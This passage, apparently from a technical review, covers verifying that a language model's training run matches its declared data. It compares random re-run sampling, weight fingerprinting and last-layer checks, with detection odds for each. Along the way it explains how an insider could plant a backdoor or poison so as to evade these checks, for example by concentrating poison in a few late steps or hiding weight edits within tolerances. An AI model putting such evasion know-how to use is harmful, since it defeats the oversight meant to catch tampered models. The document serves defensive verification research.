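1. The trainer commits to the state at every segment boundary, usually with the top hash of a Merkle tree.
2. A random number that nobody could have known beforehand determines which segments the verifier will re-run.
3. The trainer hands over the state at the start of each of these segments, and the verifier checks its hash against the commitment.
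4. The verifier loads the state and repeats the segment with the declared batches and settings.
5. The verifier hashes the resulting state and compares it with the committed hash. If exact bits are out of reach, it measures the difference and applies a tolerance.

*OVIG* derives the random number by hashing the trainer's commitments with a value that becomes public only later. For *ReplayAudit*, a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) propose drand, a public service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. The verifier takes the first number published after the trainer submits its commitment, so neither side can wait for a convenient one.

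To see why the order matters, suppose a tenth of 1,000 segments are false and the verifier re-runs 50 at random. The chance that the sample includes no false segments is less than 1 in 200. But a trainer who already knew the random number could make a trivial change to its record, hash it again and see which segments would be selected. After a few hundred attempts, it would probably find a version for which the sample included no false segments.

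Xia and colleagues tried the procedure on a 100-step fine-tuning run of a 7-billion-parameter model, though their prototype generated its random numbers locally. They planted three faults: a false loss at step 19, a false weight-update size at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The prototype randomly picked ten steps to check. The verifier accepted the first seven and stopped at step 35, where the trainer had reported an update size of 0 but the re-run gave 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds, and the training took 363.

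Checking eight steps took that long partly because Xia and colleagues draw single steps instead of whole segments. To repeat a step, the verifier has to start from a checkpoint up to five steps earlier, and it sometimes also repeats the preceding interval to check a reported loss. Checking the eight steps required computing 34 steps. When the verifier checked every step of another 100-step run, it computed 395. Drawing whole segments and repeating each one once avoids this duplication.

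Checking can also take much less time than training. Training steps must run in order, but the record supplies a starting state for every segment, so a verifier can re-run many segments at once. In a 90-day run of 100,000 steps, a segment of 100 steps takes about 2.2 hours on a cluster as fast as the trainer's. Fifty segments take four and a half days on one such cluster, or 2.2 hours on fifty. For a model as small as Open-1B, one H100 can repeat a segment in roughly a day. About 850 H100s could therefore repeat the whole 28-day run in roughly a day.

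### The odds of catching a false segment

If a share *s* of the segments is false, one random draw lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − *s*. The chance that *k* different draws all land on honest segments is at most (1 − *s*)ᵏ. *SciCheck* therefore gives this lower bound:

P(catching at least one false segment) ≥ 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

The true probability is slightly higher, because every honest segment that the verifier draws leaves a larger share of false ones among the rest. With *N* segments, of which *F* are false, the exact value is

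1 − (*N* − *F*)/*N* × (*N* − *F* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … (*k* factors)

If only one segment is false, this reduces to *k*/*N*, since the verifier succeeds only if that segment is among its *k* draws.

Consider a training run of 100,000 steps divided into 1,000 segments, of which the verifier re-runs 50 chosen at random. If the trainer falsified 10% of the segments, the probability that the sample includes at least one of them is at least 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. If the trainer falsified only one segment, the probability that the sample includes it is 50/1,000, or 5%.

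| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance that 50 re-runs catch one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 29 |
| 500 | almost 100% | 5 |

These figures assume that every false segment fails when the verifier re-runs it. An exact comparison ensures this, but a loose tolerance may not.

The number of re-runs needed to catch a trainer who falsifies a fixed share of the segments hardly depends on the length of the run. If a tenth of the segments are false, a 95% chance of catching the trainer takes about 29 re-runs, whether the run has a thousand segments or a million. If only one segment is altered, the number of re-runs grows in proportion to the length of the run, from 950 for a thousand segments to 950,000 for a million.

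### Checking claimed work

Sampling is a good way to find out whether a trainer did the work it claims. A company that charges for fine-tuning and skips some of it saves little unless it skips a lot, and then checking a few segments will probably expose it. Jin and colleagues calculate that a client who checks 1% of 1,000 blocks of computation has about a 65% chance of catching a company that altered 10% of them. They add that being caught once would permanently destroy the client's trust, which should discourage the company from trying.

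The strength of this deterrent depends on the probability of detection, *p*. Suppose the company gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *L* if the client catches it. It should then expect to lose by cheating when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. This requires *L* to be a little over half of *G* if *p* is 65%, more than 19 times *G* if *p* is 5%, and more than 99 times *G* if *p* is 1%. *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning for a blockchain whose participants earn rewards by training models, and proves that, with well-chosen settings, a rational participant does best by training honestly. The argument is weaker for an intelligence service that plants a backdoor through an insider, because it may have little to lose if someone finds the backdoor.

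Governments that check each other's training runs could also start with a sample. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* recommends choosing the methods that give the highest detection probability for the least overhead, counting the pauses to save checkpoints, the storage and the computation for re-runs. It also notes that in arms control the strictest verification measures may make states less willing to comply, and therefore suggests looking for less demanding partial checks that can trigger more demanding ones. A random sample can serve as a partial check, because a verifier who finds something odd in ten segments can ask for a hundred more. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a design for monitoring AI data centres, likewise relies on random samples from committed records to keep the overhead low.

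### Backdoors that need few altered steps

How well random sampling catches a backdoor depends on how many segments the attacker has to alter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

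A re-run reproduces any poison in the committed dataset, so sampling helps only against undeclared changes. For example, an insider might commit to a clean dataset, then slip poisoned documents into the batches during training. If the documents land in 250 different steps and the verifier re-runs a random 1% of all steps, it misses each altered step with probability 0.99. It misses all 250 with probability 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, so it catches the insider about 92% of the time. If the insider needs to alter only one step, the verifier catches the change 1% of the time.

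An insider who knows how the verifier works would put the documents in consecutive steps rather than scatter them. Since the verifier re-runs whole segments, the chance of detection depends on how many segments contain an altered step. In the 100,000-step run, 250 altered steps in a row fit into three segments of 100 steps. Re-running 10 of the 1,000 segments would have only a 3% chance of catching them. Shorter segments raise that chance for the same amount of computation. If the trainer divides the run into 10,000 segments of 10 steps, the verifier can re-run 100 of them. The altered steps then fill 25 segments, and the chance of catching them rises to 22%.

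Souly and colleagues tested whether poisoning a few training steps has a lasting effect on Pythia-6.9B, using a trigger that makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed training from three different checkpoints with batches of 1,024 sequences, all poisoned. After four such batches, the trigger had a high success rate at every checkpoint. They then trained the checkpoint from step 142,000 on five poisoned batches and continued with clean data to the end of the original schedule, about a thousand steps later. The success rate fell only slowly, and scores on standard tests barely changed. A verifier who re-ran a random 1% of the segments would have a 99% chance of missing five consecutive altered steps in one segment.

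Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model for 250 steps to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor's success rate dropped almost to zero. This is only partly reassuring, because the training targeted the behaviour they had planted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't target it as precisely. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work in which backdoors in larger models survived safety training, although the researchers had planted those backdoors after pretraining. So concentrated poison can last through further pretraining, but these experiments don't show it lasting through realistic post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant).

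An attacker could avoid this problem by acting later. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a hundred poisoned examples at the very end were enough to make it comply with harmful requests after a trigger. With 32 examples per step, these fit into a few steps. The same attack was mostly ineffective at the start of fine-tuning, because training on the clean data that followed gradually removed the backdoor. It was also ineffective at the end if the learning rate was falling towards zero. The best opportunity is therefore probably near the end of post-training, while the learning rate is still high enough for a few steps to implant a backdoor.

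An attacker who can write to the machine's memory can also edit the weights directly in the middle of a segment, without changing the data. This takes a single altered step, so a verifier that checks 1% of steps has a 1% chance of noticing.

### Sampling in practice

*SciCheck* reports how often a random sample caught cheats in 2,700 training runs. The models were tiny, with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. One type of network classified particle physics data, another told cats from dogs, and an autoencoder learned to reproduce images of handwritten digits. Apart from the honest runs, there were three kinds of cheating:

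- flipping the sign of some of the gradient values at every step;
- corrupting some of the training data;
- stopping early, then recording the last real checkpoint as the result of every remaining step.

Each cheat affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the gradient values, data or steps. The verifier re-ran ten 50-step segments from each run. It also trained its own reference model and used it to build a statistical judge, a program that checks the trainer's reports for unusual gradients.

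The table uses the F1 score, which combines the share of cheats that the verifier rejected with the share of its rejections that were correct. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that rejects every run would score 0.40 here. The last three columns give the share of fabricated runs that the verifier wrongly accepted.

| Network | F1 | Honest runs rejected | 10% fabricated | 30% fabricated | 50% fabricated |
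|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier | 0.966 | 0% | 38% | 2% | 0% |
| Image classifier | 0.906 | 4.4% | 47% | 4% | 0% |
| Autoencoder | 0.976 | 0% | 31% | 2% | 0% |
| Most that the formula allows | – | – | 35% | 3% | 0.1% |

The verifier rejected every run with flipped signs or corrupted data. Those cheats alter every step, so it didn't matter which segments the verifier drew. It missed only fabricated runs, at roughly the rate the formula predicts. Detection was noticeably worse than predicted for the image classifier, mostly through bad luck. Of the 22 runs with 10% fabrication that passed the re-runs, 21 passed because the verifier drew no fabricated segments. In the other run, the verifier drew the segment in which training stopped, but the trainer had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, and the error fell within the tolerance. With 29 draws instead of 10, the verifier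 would catch at least 95% of runs with 10% fabrication.

The statistical judge added almost nothing to the re-runs. It works best against flipped signs, because flipping a share *s* of the gradient values multiplies their average by 1 − 2*s*. The judge's main measure depends on the square of that average, so it falls to (1 − 2*s*)² of its honest value, or 64% when *s* is 10%. At its original settings, the judge caught every run with 30% or more of the signs flipped, but at 10% it caught none on two of the three networks. Against fabricated runs it did little better than chance, because the forger had copied statistics from its own genuine training and added a little noise.

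These forgeries also contradict a claim by Jin and colleagues, who argue that a client worried about skipped training needn't re-run anything because the existence of commitments already proves that training took place. The forger in *SciCheck* had a checkpoint to commit to for every step it skipped, and only re-running showed that the weights should have moved.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, which seems to defeat the purpose of sampling. Nearly all of that time went into the reference model and the judge. The ten re-runs took at most 1.4 seconds, while retraining a 300,000-parameter network took 6 to 25 seconds. The reference model is used to train the judge and set the tolerance, so a verifier who can reproduce a run bit for bit should need neither the reference model nor the judge.

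*SciCheck* acknowledges that ten draws would catch a single altered segment with a probability of 1.5% to 12%, depending on how many segments the run has. The experiments also left out the commitments and tested only forgers who followed one fixed strategy and didn't adapt to the verifier. They used only three random seeds per configuration and one dataset per type of network.

Model size does not affect the odds, which come from counting segments, but tests on small networks can't establish whether honest segments of a large model reliably pass. Xia and colleagues provide better evidence on this. They repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and matched every bit. However, they updated only small LoRA add-ons, so they did not test full training at that size.

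### Aiming the checks

A verifier with a fixed number of re-runs can try to use them where cheating is most likely. An early scheme called Proof-of-Learning re-ran the steps with the largest weight updates. Cao and colleagues recount that other researchers soon found ways to construct records that passed verification with less computation than honest training, and that a later protocol chose its checks at random. A fixed rule lets the trainer predict which steps the verifier won't check. If the verifier re-runs only large updates, for example, a dishonest trainer can keep its false updates small.

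*ReplayAudit* combines the two approaches. The trainer reports the loss and the size of the weight update at every step. The verifier ranks the steps by how unusual these figures are, then runs 80% of its checks on the most unusual 15% of steps and the rest on a random sample of the remaining steps.

Xia and colleagues tested this on 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with five altered steps. When they quadrupled the learning rate at those steps, three of the five ranked among the most unusual, and ten checks had a 64% chance of hitting an altered step, compared with 23% for uniform draws. When they skipped the update instead, none of the five ranked among the most unusual in two runs out of three, and the chance fell to 5%.

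The same pattern appeared when they timed audits of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with enough checks for a 90% chance of a hit. For changes to the learning rate, ranking reduced the time by 49% or 67%, depending on how many steps they had altered. For skipped updates, it increased the time by 38%. These savings are optimistic, because Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks using knowledge of the attack that a real verifier wouldn't have.

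A more serious problem is that the trainer writes the reports and can falsify them. When Xia and colleagues replaced the figures for the altered steps with smooth ones, none of those steps ranked as unusual, and the method needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for uniform draws. A re-run would expose the false figures only if the verifier happened to draw one of those steps. Ranking is probably useful for finding accidents and careless fraud, but uniform draws look safer against an insider who knows the ranking rule.

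The stage of training is a better guide to which segments to check, because the trainer can't disguise it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on verifying privacy-preserving training on older GPUs, describes a scheme in which the verifier can check each step *t* with its own hidden probability *p*ₜ, as long as the expected total number of checks stays the same. An attacker who alters a set of steps is caught with a probability of 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*ₜ) over those steps. The verifier can therefore check more often in the phases most valuable to an attacker.

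Suppose post-training takes up the last 20 of 1,000 segments and the verifier can re-run about 50 segments. The table shows the chance of catching a single altered segment under three plans.

| Plan | Altered segment in the last 20 | Altered segment in the other 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Same odds everywhere | 5% | 5% |
| 50% odds for each of the last 20 | 50% | 4.1% |
| Re-run all of the last 20 | 100% | 3.1% |

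Re-running all of post-training reduces the chance of detecting a change elsewhere by only about two percentage points. This seems well worth doing because late changes are the most likely to remain in the released model. The plan works only if post-training is short. If reinforcement learning takes up a third of the run's computation, re-running all of it uses that much again.

If some segments are more likely to be sampled than others, the verifier has to keep those odds hidden, like the draws, until the trainer has committed to the entire run. Otherwise, the trainer can cheat in the phases with low odds.

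None of these plans is likely to catch a single altered segment in the long pretraining phase, where the odds stay at a few percent unless the verifier re-runs most of the training. Improving those odds without so much re-running requires checking part of every step. Jin and colleagues suggest one form of this for poisoned data, in which the client checks only the block of computation that takes in the batch at each step. This would expose swapped documents anywhere in the run, but it would miss an edit to weights deeper in the network. Broader per-step checks, such as those in *Training Witnesses*, are meant to catch such edits.

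## Checking every step at reduced cost

Xia and colleagues note that a random sample is likely to miss a single false step, because the steps after it can still pass a re-run. Two methods depend less on which steps are sampled because they check part of every step. Training Witnesses fingerprints the weights at each step and re-runs about one step in a hundred. Proof-of-Training-Steps repeats every step but recomputes only the updates to the last layers.

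### Fingerprinting the weights

*Training Witnesses*, published in September 2026, describes a system that Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma designed for researchers who want to prove which data they trained on. A program on the trainer's machine writes a certificate, which is a signed chain with one record per step. For each step, the program:

1. records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer values and a hash of the batch;
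2. records the new fingerprint and the new optimizer hash after the update;
3. derives a random number from these entries and a secret, which selects about 1% of steps;
4. re-runs the step if it was selected, and compares the results.

The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next, so the certificate exposes most changes made between steps. The draw comes after both fingerprints, so the trainer can't predict it.

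A full cryptographic hash of the weights at every step would be slow, so the program shrinks the weights before hashing them. It multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a small set of fixed random directions. For example, take the row (2, 1, 4, 3) and the directions (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, −1, −3). Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives 2 + 1 + 4 + 3 = 10 for one direction and 6 + 1 − 4 − 9 = −6 for the other. The program then hashes these two numbers, called a sketch, in place of the four weights. (The real directions also have length 1, which doesn't affect the argument.)

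| Edit | New weights | New sketch |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 4, 3) | (10, −6) |
| Add 1 to one weight | (3, 1, 4, 3) | (11, −3) |
| Add 1 to one weight, subtract 1 from another | (3, 0, 4, 3) | (10, −4) |
| Add 1, subtract 2, add 1 | (3, −1, 5, 3) | (10, −6) |

Only the last edit leaves the sketch unchanged. An edit goes undetected only if its changes cancel out in both directions, which gives two equations. If it changes only two weights, there are two unknowns, and the only solution is to change nothing. With a third weight, there are more unknowns than equations, so a nonzero edit can satisfy both.

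By the same reasoning, an edit that leaves a sketch with *l* random directions unchanged must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in every row it touches. If a row has 4,096 weights and the sketch uses 41 directions, a hidden edit must change at least 42 weights in that row. That is still a tiny share of a model with two billion weights.

The optimizer values get a different hash because nobody has to recompute it later. The program mixes them with secret random numbers in several rounds, and each round has at most a one in two chance of missing a difference. The chance that twenty rounds all miss it is therefore less than one in a million.

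The certificate also includes a short hash of every fixed-length window of consecutive tokens in the training data. Someone who suspects that the model was trained on a benchmark can hash the benchmark's text in the same way and search the certificate for matches. This requires no access to the training data, but it would not detect a reworded copy of the benchmark.

### How little the theorem guarantees for one false step

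Liu and Sharma prove a soundness theorem, which limits the probability that a certificate with *k* false steps passes. Leaving out the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, the limit is

P(the certificate passes) ≤ (1 − *p* · *g*/*n*)ᵏ

Here *p* is the chance that the program re-runs a given step, *n* is the number of weights in the model, and *g* is the smallest number of weights that a hidden edit can change.

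For a model with 2.02 billion weights, *p* = 0.01 and *g* = 42, the guaranteed chance of catching one false step is about one in five billion. With a thousand false steps, it is about one in five million. The guarantee is this weak because, when the program re-runs a step, it compares the sketch, all the optimizer values and just one randomly chosen weight. If an edit leaves the sketch and the optimizer values unchanged, the program can catch it only by choosing a weight that the edit changed.

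Most kinds of cheating are much easier to catch than this worst case. Using a different batch changes the gradients and therefore the optimizer's running values, so re-running that step would expose the change. The chance of detection is then 1% for one false step and 1 − 0.99ᵏ for *k* false steps, which is the random sampling formula applied to single steps instead of segments.

If 1% of the run is repeated, sampling single steps gives a 92% chance of detecting an insider who poisons 250 consecutive steps, compared with 3% for sampling 100-step segments. It helps much less against a backdoor planted in five steps, like the one in Pythia-6.9B, which it has only about a 5% chance of detecting.

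The sketch is most useful against changes between steps, because the program compares fingerprints at every join, not just at 1% of them. The proof doesn't establish this protection, because it assumes that the program makes each step start from exactly the weights that the previous step produced. If an intruder changes the weights between a step's first and second fingerprints, the certificate records the altered weights as that step's result, and only a re-run would reveal the edit.

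Comparing all the weights whenever the program re-runs a step would raise the guaranteed chance of catching a single false step to about 1%. This would probably add little time, since the program re-runs so few steps.

A trainer might also repeat the whole run until the draws happen to miss every false step. To prevent this, the verifier allows one attempt per run and treats an aborted run as a failure. Liu and Sharma add that getting a false certificate accepted would take about a hundred full training runs on average, which is impractical. That estimate holds only if about 460 steps are false, whereas a trainer with one false step would succeed on the first attempt 99% of the time.

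### Tests of detection and overhead

Liu and Sharma inserted undeclared sequences into the training data, removed declared ones, and substituted some sequences for others. Re-running 1% of steps detected all three kinds of alteration with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. The detection rates closely matched the theory. But Liu and Sharma spread the alterations evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random sampling to detect, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would catch an attacker who concentrates them.

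Detecting removed data can require a different check from detecting added data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud) proposes a statistical check based on a model's tendency to temporarily fit recently seen text unusually well. The check can support a claim that the trainer used certain data, but it did not reliably detect extra data in Liu and Sharma's comparison.

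They also tampered with the weights of a 100-million-parameter model. The sketch detected random changes spread over the weights almost every time. When they changed only particular parts of the model, the edits that escaped detection had almost no effect on its output. They then optimised a model to evade the sketch, but the sketch still detected every altered model they report. These results are more encouraging than the theorem, but come from a small model and a limited set of attacks. In the experiments, an edit counted as detected only if it changed the sketch by more than about one part in 100,000, whereas the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

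The largest model in the overhead tests had 2.02 billion parameters and was split across two H100 GPUs. Training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. The GPUs spent part of each step waiting for data from each other, and the program used that time to copy the optimizer values to ordinary memory. In a separate test that kept one GPU fully busy with a 1.03-billion-parameter model, utilisation fell by less than 3%.

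The trainer can reduce the copying further. Suppose a copy takes a tenth as long as a training step, so copying at every step adds 10%. Copying only every fifth step adds 2%, but a re-run then has to start from the last copy and repeat two extra steps on average. If 1% of steps are selected, these extra steps add another 2%, for a total of 4%.

To save GPU memory, the program doesn't keep the old weights. To re-run a step, it recovers them by subtracting the update from the new weights. Rounding can make this inexact. For example, in FP16, 2048 + 1 gives 2048, and subtracting 1 then gives 2047. An honest re-run could therefore start from slightly different weights than the original step did, which is a problem because the comparison is supposed to be exact.

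The verifier can check the certificate on one CPU core by reading it as a stream, and the memory required doesn't grow with the certificate's length. The trainer's machine does all the re-runs, so the verifier needs neither a matching GPU nor the training data.

### The secret on the trainer's machine

This convenience requires trusting a program that runs on the trainer's machine. The program contains the secret keys that sign the records and help select the steps to re-run. A trainer who extracted them could sign a certificate for training that never took place. The program signs each record with a new key derived from the previous one, so a stolen key would let the trainer forge all later records but would not help rewrite earlier ones.

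Liu and Sharma protect the keys with white-box cryptography, which aims to hide a key inside a program even from someone who can read and change every instruction. They assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate the program's protected part. This is a strong assumption. In WhibOx (2024), a white-box cryptography contest, developers submitted programs that sign messages with a hidden key, and attackers tried to extract the keys. The three prize-winning attackers broke 46, 32 and 38 programs. In the 2021 contest, no program survived more than two days. A trainer has the program for the whole training run, which can last months.

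The contest programs were in source code and all used the same signature algorithm, so the results don't carry over directly. In a small test of their own, Liu and Sharma gave the AI model Kimi K3 a copy of the software and asked it to produce a valid certificate for a run with undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and they don't claim that the program is fully secure. The program also shares a Python process with the trainer's code, and they describe their protection against tampering there as best-effort. The program's security may be enough to deter a researcher from secretly training on a benchmark, but an intelligence service would have far more time and expertise.

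The more compute-intensive alternative is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. According to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026), a zkVM logs every intermediate state of a program, with one row per instruction, and encodes the log as a system of equations. For example, the equations for an addition require the recorded result to equal the sum of the two recorded inputs.

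Liu and Sharma's theorem assumes such a secure method, but their measured overheads come from the obfuscated program. A zkVM would remove the need to hide a key from the trainer. However, proving only the record-keeping would not be enough, because the trainer could feed invented results into a correctly running program. The proof would also have to cover the re-runs, which contain the heavy computation.

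### Recomputing only the last layers

In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by having the verifier check on its own machine. In their protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, the verifier starts from the same weights as the trainer and runs the model on the declared batch. The verifier then updates only the last layers and compares them with the trainer's.

For a single step, the verifier can compute the last layer's updates exactly without running the rest of the backward pass. The backward pass starts from the loss and works back through the model, so it reaches the last layer first. That layer's gradient depends only on its inputs and on how its output affects the loss, and both are available once the model has processed the batch.

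For example, a model with one weight in each of two layers might predict *v* × *u* × *x*, with *u* = 2 in the early layer and *v* = 3 in the last. If the input *x* is 1 and the correct answer is 5, the model predicts 6 and the error is 1. The gradient for *v* is the error times the layer's input, 1 × 2 = 2, and the gradient for *u* is the error times *v* times *x*, 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. With a learning rate of 0.05, the trainer moves *v* to 2.9 and *u* to 1.85. A verifier who updates only *v* and leaves *u* at 2 also gets 2.9.

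If both continue with the same example, their results diverge. The trainer's next value for *v* is about 2.866, but the verifier, still using *u* = 2, gets 2.82. To continue the check, the verifier needs the trainer's new early layers after each step. Seddik and colleagues found that detection got worse when they verified two to four steps at once on Llama-3.2-1B.

Two common training practices also break the shortcut. Many trainers shrink the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit, and this length depends on every layer. The verifier would have to trust the length the trainer reports or compute the full gradient. Some models, including those in Liu and Sharma's overhead tests, use the same weights in their first and last layers, and the gradient for those shared weights depends on the full backward pass.

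### Poisoned batches in four small models

Seddik and colleagues tested the protocol on full fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B, Falcon3-1B, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They poisoned between 10% and 100% of the examples in a batch while declaring a clean batch to the verifier. One type of poison taught the model to refuse harmless requests that contained a trigger, and the other taught it to comply with harmful requests.

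The refusal attack worked well. With 25% of the examples poisoned, the models refused 69% to 88% of requests with the trigger. They also refused 15% to 46% of requests without it, so ordinary testing would probably have exposed the attack. At 10%, the attack was less conspicuous but weaker, with refusal rates of 16% to 56% with the trigger and 6% to 11% without it. The attack on harmful requests usually required much more poisoned data to have a large effect.

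To detect the poison, the verifier measures the distance between its own last layer and the trainer's. It sets the threshold from the distances between repeated honest runs. Seddik and colleagues report the ratio of the distance under attack to the distance in an honest run. When the verifier checked only the last layer, this ratio increased clearly at 10% poison for three of the models, but only at 50% for Llama-3.2-1B. Checking one to five of the preceding layers as well made the attack on Llama visible at lower rates. For Falcon3-1B, checking a few extra layers with 3.7% of the model's parameters noticeably improved detection.

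The tests also covered a trainer who secretly runs up to three poisoned steps before reporting one. On the smaller Qwen model, three hidden steps made the distance more than three times as large as a single poisoned step did. A trainer therefore doesn't escape detection by adding hidden steps between the reported ones.

These tests don't cover the low poisoning rates that matter most in pretraining. An insider who puts one poisoned document into a batch of 1,024 sequences poisons only about 0.1% of it, and it is unknown whether the resulting difference would exceed the threshold. A single overall distance can also hide a large change to a few weights. For example, if rounding changes each of 100 million weights by 0.000001, the total distance is 0.01. Changing one weight by 0.001, a thousand times the usual difference, increases the total by only 0.5%. *OVIG* therefore compares the distribution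 of differences instead.

Deterministic training would solve both problems. Seddik and colleagues already require the trainer and the verifier to use identical hardware. If the software were also deterministic, the distance between an honest trainer's result and the verifier's would be exactly zero, and the verifier could reject any difference.

Verification was up to three times as fast as training. It probably can't be much faster for a large model, because the verifier still has to run the forward pass, which is roughly a third of the arithmetic in a training step. A verifier who checks every step therefore needs about a third of the trainer's computation. The method doesn't suit LoRA fine-tuning, which usually leaves the last layer unchanged. Seddik and colleagues haven't tested it on pretraining or reinforcement learning.

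### What the last layers can't reveal

Poisoned data usually affects the last layers because it changes the loss, where the backward pass begins, but a direct edit to an earlier layer may leave them unchanged. In the two-weight model, suppose an intruder changes *u* from 1.85 to 1.5 just after the update. The last weight is still 2.9, so the step passes the check. At the next step, the verifier receives 1.5 as the starting value for *u*, and the later computation is consistent with that value. The hidden edits in *BadEngram* were all in a separate memory component, so checking only the last layers would probably miss a similar edit made during training.

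AFTUNE, by Jin and colleagues, instead lets the verifier check a different block of layers at each step. If a model has eight equal blocks and only one was edited, a verifier that checks one at random has a one in eight chance of picking the edited block. This is no better than re-running an eighth of the steps in full. Checking single blocks works better for poisoned data, which normally changes the gradients in every block, so checking any one of them would be enough.

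### Comparing the two methods

| | Training Witnesses | Proof-of-Training-Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the trainer | Up to 19% more time for a 2.02-billion-parameter model | Sending the weights at every step |
| Work for the verifier | Reading the certificate on a CPU | About a third of the training computation |
| What the verifier receives | The certificate, the starting state and the final model | The weights at every step, the data and the recipe |
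| One step with undeclared data | About a 1% chance of detection | Detected if the distance exceeds the threshold |
| One edit to an early layer between steps | Detected if it changes the sketch enough | Missed |
| One edit to an early layer during a step | At most about a 1% chance of detection | Missed |
| Trust in the trainer's machine | The obfuscated program must withstand the trainer | None |

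Sending the weights is a serious obstacle for large models. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-parameter model would require 2 terabytes per step, or 200 petabytes over 100,000 steps, about 14 times the size of a thousand full checkpoints of the same model. The verifier would therefore probably have to work inside the trainer's data centre.

A verifier with a third of the training computation could instead re-run a random third of the steps in full. This would give a 33% chance of catching any single false step, whether the trainer changed the data or the weights. Checking the last layers at every step is better against poisoned data if the poison has a large enough effect on those layers, but it would not catch direct edits to earlier layers.

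Both methods together would cover undeclared data at every step and most edits between steps. The remaining gap is an edit to an early layer in the middle of a step, which only a re-run of that step can reveal. If the program re-ran 10% of steps instead of 1%, the chance of catching most such edits would rise to about 10%, and the trainer would do roughly 9% more computation.

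## Comparing results when the bits do not match

A verifier who can't reproduce a run bit for bit can still check whether a re-run ends close to the recorded weights. The trainer can then use ordinary software, and the verifier can use a different GPU. But the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a trainer who knows that limit may be able to hide a change within it.

### Distance and tolerance

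To check a segment, the verifier loads the recorded weights at its start, repeats the steps and compares its own result, *W*′, with the recorded result, *W*. It accepts the segment if

d(*W*, *W*′) ≤ *δ*

where *d* is a distance and *δ* is the tolerance. The most common choice for *d* is the ordinary straight-line distance: subtract each weight from its counterpart, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

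In the two-weight model, an honest step changes the weights from (1, 2) to (0.85, 1.95). A verifier on another GPU might get (0.850001, 1.950001), which is about 0.0000014 away. If an intruder changes the second weight to 1.90 before the program saves it, the distance is about 0.05. A tolerance of 0.001 would accept the honest result and reject the altered one, but it would also accept an edit that changed the second weight to 1.9505.

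The raw distance depends on the size of the model and the length of the segment, so verifiers usually normalize it. *SciCheck* divides it by the distance the weights moved during the re-run, which is 0.158 here, so the intruder's edit scores 0.32. Choi and colleagues divide it by the average of the distances the weights moved in the re-run and in the record, which gives 0.30.

To calibrate the tolerance, the verifier re-runs segments that it knows to be honest, usually from its own training run, and records the largest difference. The tolerance has to be higher than this, or honest trainers will fail. Verifiers also add a safety margin because they have seen only a few honest segments. *SciCheck* uses ten times the largest honest difference, and the resulting tolerance for its image classifier ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. An edit that scored 0.32 would fail with one verifier and pass with another.

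### Proof-of-Learning

This kind of check goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which was meant to prove who trained a model rather than to detect backdoors. If someone steals a model and a court has to decide who trained it, the thief and the owner hold the same weights, but only the owner should have a record of the training. A company that spreads training over many untrusted machines could also use such records to confirm that each machine did its share.

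The procedure goes as follows:

1. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps, together with the batch indices, hashes of the data and the settings.
2. The trainer encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have published first.
3. The verifier checks the initial weights. They must either look random or come from an earlier model that has its own record.
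4. For each pass through the data, the verifier ranks the saved intervals by how far the weights moved and re-runs the largest few.
5. The verifier accepts the record if every re-run ends within the tolerance.

The check on the initial weights stops a thief from claiming that stolen weights came from random initialization. It uses a standard statistical test of whether numbers come from a given distribution, and the test is sensitive. Jia and colleagues found that a small image classifier failed it after seven training steps on average and a larger one after a single step, when both were still barely better than guessing.

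Jia and colleagues argued that forging a convincing record would take at least as much computation as training the model. This is a reasonable standard for ownership disputes, because a thief who has to pay for a full training run gains little from the theft. But it offers little protection against backdoors. Choi and colleagues point out that Proof-of-Learning only has to withstand adversaries who use less computation than the original training run. A trainer who plants a backdoor has usually paid for the whole run already, and a state might be willing to pay for another.

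### How honest differences grow

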